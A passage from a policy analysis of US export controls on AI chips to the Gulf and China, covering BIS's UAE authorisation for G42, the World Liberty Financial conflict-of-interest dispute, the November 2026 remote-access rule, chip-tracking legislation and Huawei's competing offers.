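STA, or Strategic Trade Authorization, lets exporters ship some military and dual-use goods to trusted buyers without a licence if they meet certain conditions and keep records. The American companies can use it, for instance, to bring in thermal imaging cameras to guard their data centres. Steptoe (2026), a law firm, warns exporters that G42 and Core42 do not have this wider privilege.

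BIS approved the American companies' subsidiaries automatically but approved G42's only by name. Khazna, the G42 company constructing the buildings for Stargate UAE, is not named. This should not be a problem while Khazna supplies only buildings, power and cooling, but it would probably need a licence to own the chips inside. The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors.

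Anthropic is not on the list, and the rule contains no explanation for this. The company can presumably still use chips in the UAE that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which offer its models to customers. But OpenAI and xAI can install as many of their own chips there as they like, while Anthropic would need a licence or BIS's approval. This difference matters little as long as Anthropic is willing to rent chips in the UAE rather than own them.

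BIS did not put MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, on the list, but wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. This statement is in the rule's introduction, not in the regulation itself. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) concludes that the statement authorises nothing on its own, so these shipments still need individual review.

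Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must notify the company within five days of the decision. BIS says it will consider American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance. In ordinary licensing, the Defense and Energy Departments can also review applications and appeal against decisions they oppose. The new procedure mentions neither department, even though approval covers every future shipment rather than a single order.

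### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 have their status for only 270 days, until 6 April 2027. In its introduction to the rule, BIS says they will have to apply to keep it if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. Read literally, the regulation itself is stricter. Even if the companies become American, their approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If G42 has to use the 30-day procedure, it would need to apply by early March to be sure of a decision in time.

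BIS did not define "US company". In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), June Park, the political economist who compared the Saudi and Emirati terms, suggests that G42 might have to move its headquarters, come under an American parent or change its shareholders. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might put its most sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board. G42 could register a company in Delaware within days and leave Sheikh Tahnoon in control, whereas selling a majority stake would end his control.

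Emirati officials have indicated that they plan the larger change, with American investors owning most of G42, according to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority interest to a US company. G42 has made no public commitment. It told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the United States and was always assessing its options. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring.

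Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause. Some think Washington wanted to reward the UAE while keeping a way out in case AI technology reached China. It may also want something to trade for other concessions, perhaps over the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Or it may want a government stake, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel. This last explanation has the least support in the text, which doesn't mention a government shareholding. The automatic expiry forces G42 to ask again, which would give the administration a chance to review the arrangement or seek concessions.

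Becoming American could damage part of G42's business. The company offers other governments "sovereign" computing, which lets them run AI on G42's machines while keeping the legal and political control they would have over their own. American police with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the data is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch" of G42's sovereign data centres.

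He is probably right about customers whose main concern is American jurisdiction. But anyone who relies on G42 for computing power already depends on Washington to keep supplying chips, so G42 could never offer complete sovereignty. The change would make little difference to machines that OpenAI rents, because OpenAI is already under American law. In the AI race, a sale would move G42's reported fifth of the UAE's chips to the American side, at least on paper, but the land, the electricity and probably most of the staff would still be in Abu Dhabi.

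If the status lapsed, G42 would keep the chips it had already received but would have to apply for licences again. The Emirati government could still buy chips for its own agencies, but it could not use its exemption to supply G42, because every end user must be approved and government contractors are not.

The deadline also gives G42 a reason to take delivery early. The first phase of Stargate UAE needs about 100,000 chips, and the rule would let G42 import all of them before April if Nvidia had them to sell. Some might then sit in storage while American data centres wait for the same type of chip.

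The UAE has some leverage over the renewal. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington. Emirati funds have also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and an administration that wants this investment to continue will hesitate to cut off G42's chips.

### Chips as a reward for military support

BIS justified the rule mainly by the UAE's value as an ally. It cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It also called the UAE America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and a regional leader in controlling sensitive exports.

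According to the Wall Street Journal article, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Its officials had lobbied against the war, but the country joined after Iranian drones hit it hard. UAE officials also went directly to the White House to ask again for better export status, and got a more sympathetic hearing than before. An American official told the newspaper that the UAE had shown itself to be a reliable ally by fighting.

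The Emiratis pointed to India, which had moved up to A:5 after becoming a Major Defense Partner. The comparison is imperfect because India had by then joined three of the four international groups whose members coordinate their export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, noted in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the UAE belongs to none of the four, unlike every other country in A:5. She also described the UAE as a leading hub for smuggling controlled goods to China and the Middle East. Membership would have shown that the UAE could run a control system to other countries' standards, though it would not by itself keep AI chips out of China.

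The economic argument is weaker than it looks. BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, but Japan, the largest direct investor, held only about $800 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Commerce Department's own statistics. BIS was probably counting pledges, or shares that Emirati funds hold in American companies. These investments also do not make a data centre in Abu Dhabi more secure, whatever their true value.

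The rule offers much more evidence of the UAE's military help than of its ability to protect chips. Governments often reward allies with technology, and the UAE took real risks, but shooting down missiles does not show that it can check who rents a cluster. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states to ask for similar terms, and Morgan Lewis expects the rule to serve as a template for them.

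### The World Liberty Financial dispute

Critics suspect another motive. World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company founded in 2024 and run by the families of President Trump and Steve Witkoff, his envoy to the Middle East. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal first reported the sheikh's stake a year later. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 shows income of $263 million from the sale.

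*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX also invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a World Liberty token designed to stay worth one dollar. The issuer of such a token typically holds the dollars behind it and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year.

Warren called the July rule a "corrupt deal" and demanded that Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testify about it, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). A month earlier, she had published a report listing at least ten administration decisions that benefited the UAE after the investments. Her August letter cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled Commerce Department staff who warned that technology could reach China.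 It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that American intelligence had intercepted messages about a Chinese plan to use G42 to steal American technology. She asked Lutnick whether and how his department had analyzed these risks.

The White House denies any conflict of interest. David Wachsman, a World Liberty spokesman, said neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the sale, and called claims linking it to chip policy "100% false", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Kessler told a House committee that he had not discussed Emirati chips with the Trump family or World Liberty. He did not answer when Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked whether Lutnick had, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026). In the letter, she and the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Lutnick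 whether the White House had requested the change, and whether the State, Defense and Energy Departments had agreed to it.

The denial of a conflict of interest is hard to accept. Sheikh Tahnoon was paying a company partly owned by the president's family while asking the president's officials for chips, and that is a conflict whether or not anyone mentioned the two together. But this does not mean the money bought the rule. The UAE had been asking for chips since the Biden administration, and the decision came eighteen months after the purchase, with a war in between. The war explains the timing well, but not why BIS added a favourable sentence about MGX, an investment fund with no obvious military role.

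Documents and testimony could settle some of this, and the Democrats will soon be able to demand them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in the November midterm elections. It lists the administration's chip export decisions among the subjects that Democrats intend to examine. Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, has promised to investigate the "Trump crypto schemes", and Jamie Raskin, the likely chairman of the Judiciary Committee, also plans to examine the family's cryptocurrency ventures, according to *Dem lawmakers gleefully plan to target Trump family crypto firm*, an article in The Post Millennial, a conservative news site.

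The new Congress meets in January, three months before G42's status lapses, so hearings could make a quiet renewal difficult. Reversing the rule would be much harder than holding hearings. If Trump vetoed a bill to restore the licence requirement, Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override him. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need dozens of Republican votes. Mohammed Soliman, an AI infrastructure specialist, doubts the rule will be completely reversed, because American hyperscalers and the Gulf now depend too much on each other.

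A court may also examine the payments. In October a shareholder in Circle, an American company that issues a competing dollar token, sued Trump and World Liberty on Circle's behalf. He alleges the Emirati investments broke the clause of the US Constitution that bars federal officials from accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Circle says it neither started nor authorised the suit.

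### What the end of case-by-case review changes

The most obvious gain for listed buyers is time. A licence could take months, and The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals*, an article by two of Leber's co-authors, describes how the administration repeatedly failed to process applications on schedule. OpenAI or G42 can now take delivery as soon as a supplier has chips and a building is ready. BIS estimated that the rule would mean about 50 fewer licence applications a year for all kinds of goods, saving 25 hours of form-filling worth $950. The problem for companies was clearly the wait, not the forms. But about one application a week seems few enough for officials to have examined each closely and still answered promptly.

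The rule also removes the legal limit on quantity. In 2025 BIS allowed G42 the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Leber and colleagues write that state-backed Emirati companies can now buy millions of chips. The rule allows this, but it is far more than Nvidia could deliver or the UAE could power in the near future. The war also discourages investment, especially since Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and G42 has fewer skilled staff than an American hyperscaler.

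BIS states that the rule will not compromise the building of data centres in the United States, but the rule does not test whether American buyers can get enough chips, unlike BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China. Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks had proposed making chip companies serve American customers before buyers in countries such as China and, in Warren's view, the UAE. The Senate passed the proposal in October 2025 as part of a defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version.

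The most important loss is the licence itself, because Washington could attach conditions to it. BIS could require guards, reports or a ban on Chinese customers before approving a shipment, and could ask for more before approving the next. Leber and colleagues point out that the limits on Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE were licence conditions and ended with the licences. Older shipments are probably affected too, because a standing provision of the export rules releases companies from licence conditions once they could receive the same goods without a licence. The terms attached to G42's chips in 2025, for example, may no longer bind it. In November, BIS restored part of the limit on Chinese customers with its rule on remote access.

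Approved entities must still obey the rules against supplying weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List, and Microsoft's contract with G42 remains a safeguard that does not depend on BIS. But these rules mostly punish violations after someone has found them, whereas officials learned from licence applications in advance who wanted chips, how many, and for what. The new rule therefore shifts work from review, which BIS did slowly, to enforcement, and The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech* (2026) reports that the head of BIS considers his enforcement arm understaffed.

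Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). This is a reasonable argument, because a company with unlimited access has far more to lose from a scandal than one waiting for its next 35,000 chips, so it should guard its status carefully. But it depends on BIS being willing to take that status away. Refusing one shipment is a modest penalty that officials can use often, whereas removing G42 from the list could disrupt OpenAI's largest foreign cluster and offend a wartime ally. G42 might therefore reasonably expect BIS to overlook anything short of a major breach.

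This applies even more to the eight American companies, whose approval has no expiry date. If BIS does nothing before April, those companies can keep adding chips in Abu Dhabi while G42 waits for licences again. American developers would then gain most from the rule. If BIS renews G42's status without conditions, an Emirati company can build a cluster as large as its money and electricity allow, and Washington will have given up its best chance to ask who will use it.

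## How Chinese developers use American chips abroad

Chinese developers can buy American AI chips under a BIS licence, rent them in data centres outside China, or obtain illegally diverted chips. In a licensed sale, BIS knows who bought the chips and how many, but it cannot get them back. Rented chips stay in a third country, where the operator can cut the customer off. Because diversion is illegal, no reliable totals exist. Renting is the most obvious risk in the Gulf, because a cluster the size of Stargate UAE would be hard to move but easy to rent out.

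### Licensed sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets the terms. BIS previously presumed denial for such sales, but it now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within these limits, with a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900, and the B200 is far too powerful to qualify.

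The seller must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. China may receive no more than half as many units of a product as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The chips are made in Taiwan but must pass through the United States on the way to China, which lets the US government collect a 25% tariff.

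These terms apply only to buyers in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a company with a Chinese parent applies for the same chips anywhere else. BIS might approve H200s for an Alibaba data centre in Hangzhou, but it would probably refuse them to an Alibaba subsidiary in Riyadh.

American companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). The figures come from confidential records that Republican Brian Mast released in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the approved chips equal at least 880,000 H100s, more than three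 times what BIS licensed for G42 and Humain combined in November 2025.

The committee objected that some of the buyers were on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000. Together, the four account for 31% of the total. But only Tencent was firmly on the list when BIS decided. The Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew the list, and restored them in June, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

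Few of the approved chips have reached Chinese data centres. The entries in the released records read "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that no H200s had arrived by May, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

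| Chips for China | Stage |
|---|---|
| More than 3.4 million | Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| 879,868 | Licensed, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| About 600,000 H200s | Held in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for Beijing to admit them |
| About 10,000 H200s each for several large internet companies | Delivered by November 2026 |
| Number not published | Running |

Unnamed people gave Reuters the quantities for Hong Kong and the internet companies, and its report appears in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia's accounts show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The H200 may not account for all of that, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, which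 fits the reports of about 10,000 for each of several companies. The 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion, so if that number is right, Nvidia had probably not booked most of them as sales.

Ten thousand H200s would make a useful cluster, but a small one by frontier standards. A training run a thousand times the size of GPT-3's would take about two and a half years on them.

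On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had by then largely refused to accept H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The Chinese government wants the country's companies to buy Chinese processors. It was therefore a bigger obstacle than the American government to sales of the chips that BIS had approved.

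### Renting in Southeast Asia

Chinese developers could rent American chips abroad when buying them was difficult. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, and companies in those countries built data centres to serve Chinese customers, according to an article in The National Law Review (2026). Exports to the four countries did not require a licence at the time. The October 2023 rule banned unlicensed exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" the Chinese company that rented it.

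The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 ban into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters asked whether they could sell freely to Chinese-owned companies in countries such as Malaysia. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that these sales still needed a licence. It also stated that, "until further notice", genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

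Chinese developers appear to rent far more American computing power than they buy under licence. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that November's restrictions on renting set "everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is four to seven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China, annualised from its October quarter. Nvidia expected no loss, because other customers were waiting for the chips. Some of those customers are in the Gulf, so restrictions on Malaysia could lead to earlier deliveries to Abu Dhabi.

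A study described by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which BIS does not allow into China. American officials had already claimed that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot used these chips. But a Blackwell chip would presumably leave the same pattern in a lawful data centre in Malaysia as in a secret one in China, so the patterns do not show how much either company relies on rented chips rather than smuggled ones.

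### Diversion and the Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's large customers in Southeast Asia. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, and that the Justice Department now leads the inquiry. Megaspeed says it is a legitimate company that follows the law. American authorities suspect many other companies in the region of similar conduct.

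The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects the allegation, and Huang says he never believed it. He also says Nvidia never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. But on 1 December he admitted to congressional investigators that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

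Huang's concession is credible because it went against his company's interests, but it does not establish how many chips were involved or who moved them. Business Today's *US wants tighter restrictions on AI chip sales to China* cites reports that Chinese companies gained access to at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips through businesses linked to the former executive. "Access" could mean smuggling or renting. If most of those chips are still running in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers, the sum mainly measures the rental business. Mast's committee also alleges that some of Nvidia's licence applications relied on possible smuggling fronts to supply Chinese companies.

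### What evidence there is in the Gulf

There is little public evidence of either practice in the Gulf. The best-known allegations against G42 concern its past Chinese ties and the transfer of software to Huawei, not the movement of AI chips from the Gulf to China. Senator Warren described the UAE as a leading smuggling hub, but she was referring to controlled goods in general. American intelligence reportedly intercepted a Chinese plan to use G42 to steal technology, which does not show that the plan was carried out. In November BIS named Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, but no Gulf state. However, all six Gulf monarchies had been under a licence requirement since 2023, so their absence from the new list does not show that they are free of diversion.

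That licence requirement may be the main reason for the difference. A Malaysian company could import thousands of chips and look for Chinese tenants afterwards, whereas a Gulf company had to tell BIS who would use them. The doubts that BIS settled in May 2026 concerned only countries that had needed no licence before the Diffusion Rule, so they did not apply to the Gulf. The Gulf also had few chips to divert or rent until 2025. Microsoft, which had the equivalent of 6,800 H100s there, operated under a licence that barred training for Chinese customers.

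The Gulf's past is a poor guide to its future because far more chips are coming, and since July 2026 the approved entities in the UAE have been able to import them without telling BIS in advance who the customers are. Outsiders would also find a rental contract much harder to notice than a missing shipment. For example, Humain's AMD cluster already serves customers outside Saudi Arabia, but the company has not named them all.

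### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November that took effect three days later. Companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know that it gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The restriction covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also covers companies that resell or transfer chips after they leave the United States.

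Twelve million TPP is a low threshold, equal to about 760 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to The National Law Review. At 2 kilowatts a chip, 223 B300s would need less than half a megawatt, about 0.2% of the first phase of Stargate UAE. By comparison, BIS told exporters in 2025 to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The threshold is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a licence.

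BIS adds together the computing power that all Chinese customers use at a site, so ten companies renting 30 B300s each would exceed the limit just as one company renting 300 would. Operators also cannot avoid the limit by spreading customers across several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres" as one if they share resources and balance their workloads, even if the link is purely digital. Chinese developers can still rent small amounts from unconnected operators, but those chips would be of limited use for frontier training, which depends on fast connections within a cluster.

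The rule makes chip suppliers responsible for finding out about their customers' customers. A supplier must collect evidence of the checks a foreign data centre makes on its clients, including whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control any of them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This gives suppliers a reason to refuse operators who keep their customer lists secret.

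The checks must also cover more than the company that signs the rental contract. A data centre might rent chips to a British firm that trains a model for a Chinese developer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS would count that computing power too, and that its definition includes intermediaries who provide finished models to Chinese companies. It is unclear how an operator should convert a Chinese company's chatbot queries into TPP.

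Chips used only for a "commercial recommender system", which chooses the products or videos to show a user, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption lets a Chinese shopping or social media company continue to run its recommendations on rented chips. It does not cover anything that generates new content, and the company could not use the same chips to train a language model at other times. This will be hard to verify from outside, because the same hardware can do both.

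Operators that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS did not define "significant" here, though it seems to have meant the 12 million TPP threshold. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some existing contracts may continue.

The rule leaves one large gap. Chinese companies can still rent chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been exported. The rule covers Humain's buildings in Riyadh but would not cover the data centres that the company plans to develop in the United States.

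### What the rule requires of a Gulf operator

Humain already needed a licence for its chips, and BIS could already attach conditions about customers. The main change for Humain affects chips that are already installed. If Humain imports chips for Saudi ministries and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs its permission. According to a legal summary in The National Law Review (2026), suppliers who ship without a licence must warn recipients about this restriction. It applies to whoever has the chips, even if another company imported them.

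The rules are less explicit about the approved entities in the UAE. These entities are exempt from the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, and Holland & Knight confirms that the November rule keeps that exemption. But the data centre restriction is separate and applies worldwide. BIS currently allows no licence exceptions to it, and WilmerHale found no exception for data centres run by American companies. G42 and Microsoft would therefore probably need a licence for chips going to an Abu Dhabi data centre that gives Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP.

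Exceeding the limit triggers a licence requirement for all advanced AI chips going to the data centre, including those meant for other customers. A Chinese tenant with 300 B300s could therefore bring back licensing for every later delivery to a building with tens of thousands of chips. Such a tenant would not be worth the risk to G42, which needs chips quickly for OpenAI and has to seek renewal of its own status by April 2027.

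The rule on linked data centres may make compliance harder for hyperscalers than for G42. Microsoft's cloud spans many countries, and if BIS considers its sites in Singapore and Abu Dhabi part of a unified whole, Chinese customers in Singapore could count towards the limit in Abu Dhabi. A Gulf company with one isolated campus has a much simpler calculation. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

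The rule restores part of what Washington gave up in July, but BIS now relies on suppliers and operators to ask the right questions and report any answers that raise concerns. BIS can also tell individual companies that they need a licence to supply particular buyers, which would let it act on intelligence about a Gulf data centre without changing the rules for the whole country. It has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. The threat would be hard to carry out against the UAE because it is a wartime ally and hosts OpenAI.

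### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control such services. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that BIS may lack the authority for everything in the November rule. BIS showed some of the government's own reluctance in *News and Updates* (2026), where it announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

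BIS tries to avoid the problem by controlling the chips instead of the rental service. This approach is fairly persuasive for new shipments, since BIS has often restricted exports according to their intended use. It is less persuasive when a foreign company changes tenants but the chips stay in the same building, because that is far from the usual meaning of "transfer". The basis for the 90-day deadline is also uncertain because, as WilmerHale notes, BIS did not identify which existing prohibition the required licences would lift.

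BIS now says that the 2023 ban on exports "for" Chinese companies always covered data centres where such a company was the exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that broke the ban under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable". They are hard to reconcile with BIS's older advice on cloud computing and with its statement in May 2026 that genuine operators could continue to use their chips.

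A lawsuit would be hard to win, because the 2018 export control law exempts BIS from most of the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. Gulf operators also have little reason to sue, because even if a court decided that BIS could not regulate their rental contracts, they would still depend on BIS, or on American suppliers who fear it, for the next generation of chips.

### Congress and the tracking of exported chips

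Congress may soon settle part of the dispute. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three export control measures in the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Negotiators expected to release the final text within days. As of 5 December 2026 the measures are not law, because both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

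One of the three, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop American companies from selling chips of Blackwell class or better to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The version introduced in the House would also give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and a chance to block them with a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A president could veto such a resolution, so Congress would struggle to stop a sale he wanted.

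For the Gulf, the more important part of the act concerns Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. The White House itself added provisions on this, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If these provisions stay in the final text, they could give the November restrictions the clear legal basis that BIS has lacked. That would make the restrictions harder for a later administration to drop than an ordinary rule.

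The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor a buyer's inventory. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for American government audits. Humain and Core42 rent out chips, so Nvidia might apply the requirement to them whether or not the act passes.

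Tracking would be little burden to a Gulf buyer whose chips stay where they are meant to be. It would restore some of the information BIS lost when the approved entities stopped needing licences, because officials could see where chips were even if they had not reviewed the order. It would also help G42 answer accusations of smuggling, although software alone would not be conclusive because someone with physical access to a chip could falsify its location, as Patel and colleagues warned about the Abu Dhabi campus.

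Industry executives told the Hindustan Times that mandatory tracking would discourage foreign buyers, and trade groups warned that Chinese suppliers would benefit. Some Gulf customers may well dislike tracking, particularly governments that pay G42 for "sovereign" computing and do not want American officials auditing the machines. But G42 has already offered to show Washington who is using its clusters, which would reveal much more than a chip's location. A tracker would show that a chip was in Abu Dhabi, but not that a developer in Beijing was training a model on it.

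## Whether Huawei could have supplied the Gulf instead

The trade groups' warning about Chinese suppliers is also the main argument for selling AI chips to the Gulf. David Sacks gave the best-known version in May 2025, in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. He said rejecting the Gulf states would "drive them into the arms of China" and create a "Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

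Supporters of the exports argue that the Gulf states will build AI data centres with or without American chips, and that Huawei will supply them if the US doesn't. Gulf companies and ministries would then write software for Huawei's chips and find it hard to switch. In The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*, White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said the UAE agreement would help ensure that the world builds AI with American chips and models. By March 2026 Sacks was claiming success, describing the sales to the UAE as a turning point (Combs 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

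Sacks was arguing against refusing to sell chips to the Gulf, but Washington could also have sold a limited number. The Diffusion Rule would have let the UAE reach the equivalent of 420,000 H100s by 2027, not counting American companies' chips. Huawei's capacity therefore matters mostly because it affected how hard the United States could bargain.

### Whether the Gulf would have built anyway

The Gulf states have the money and ambition to build data centres. EnterpriseAM cites figures from the property firm JLL showing about 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity in the Middle East, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 in planning. Developers have carried on despite the war with Iran. But they drew up most of these plans expecting American chips, so the plans are weak evidence of what developers would do without those chips.

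The period after October 2023 is a better test, because American licences were hard to get. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the restrictions halted or delayed flagship projects in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, but Gulf policymakers preferred American technology. Much of the construction was delayed, which gave Washington time to negotiate, although the delay might not have lasted ten years.

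American policy also gives the Gulf a reason to want a second supplier. On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). A government planning a data centre that will run for decades might buy some Chinese chips as insurance, even if American chips are much better.

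### What Huawei offered

By July 2025, Huawei had approached potential buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). It offered them low thousands of the Ascend 910B, an older AI chip, and remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China built from 384 of its better 910C chips. Huawei was not prepared to export the 910C itself because it had too few.

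None of these offers had produced a final deal. In the UAE, potential buyers including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence had shown no interest. Saudi Arabia was more open, and one person said talks with the Saudi Data & AI Authority, a government agency, were advanced.

A 910B has roughly the processing power of Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. Five thousand of them would equal about 1,600 H100s, or just over 1% of what BIS licensed for Humain a few months later. After the offer, some American officials wanted to approve the Gulf deals quickly, before Huawei could win customers and later send them larger volumes. Others thought the United States could take its time and ask for stronger security, because the offer was for only a few thousand less powerful chips. The quantities support the second view.

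### The American warning about Ascend chips

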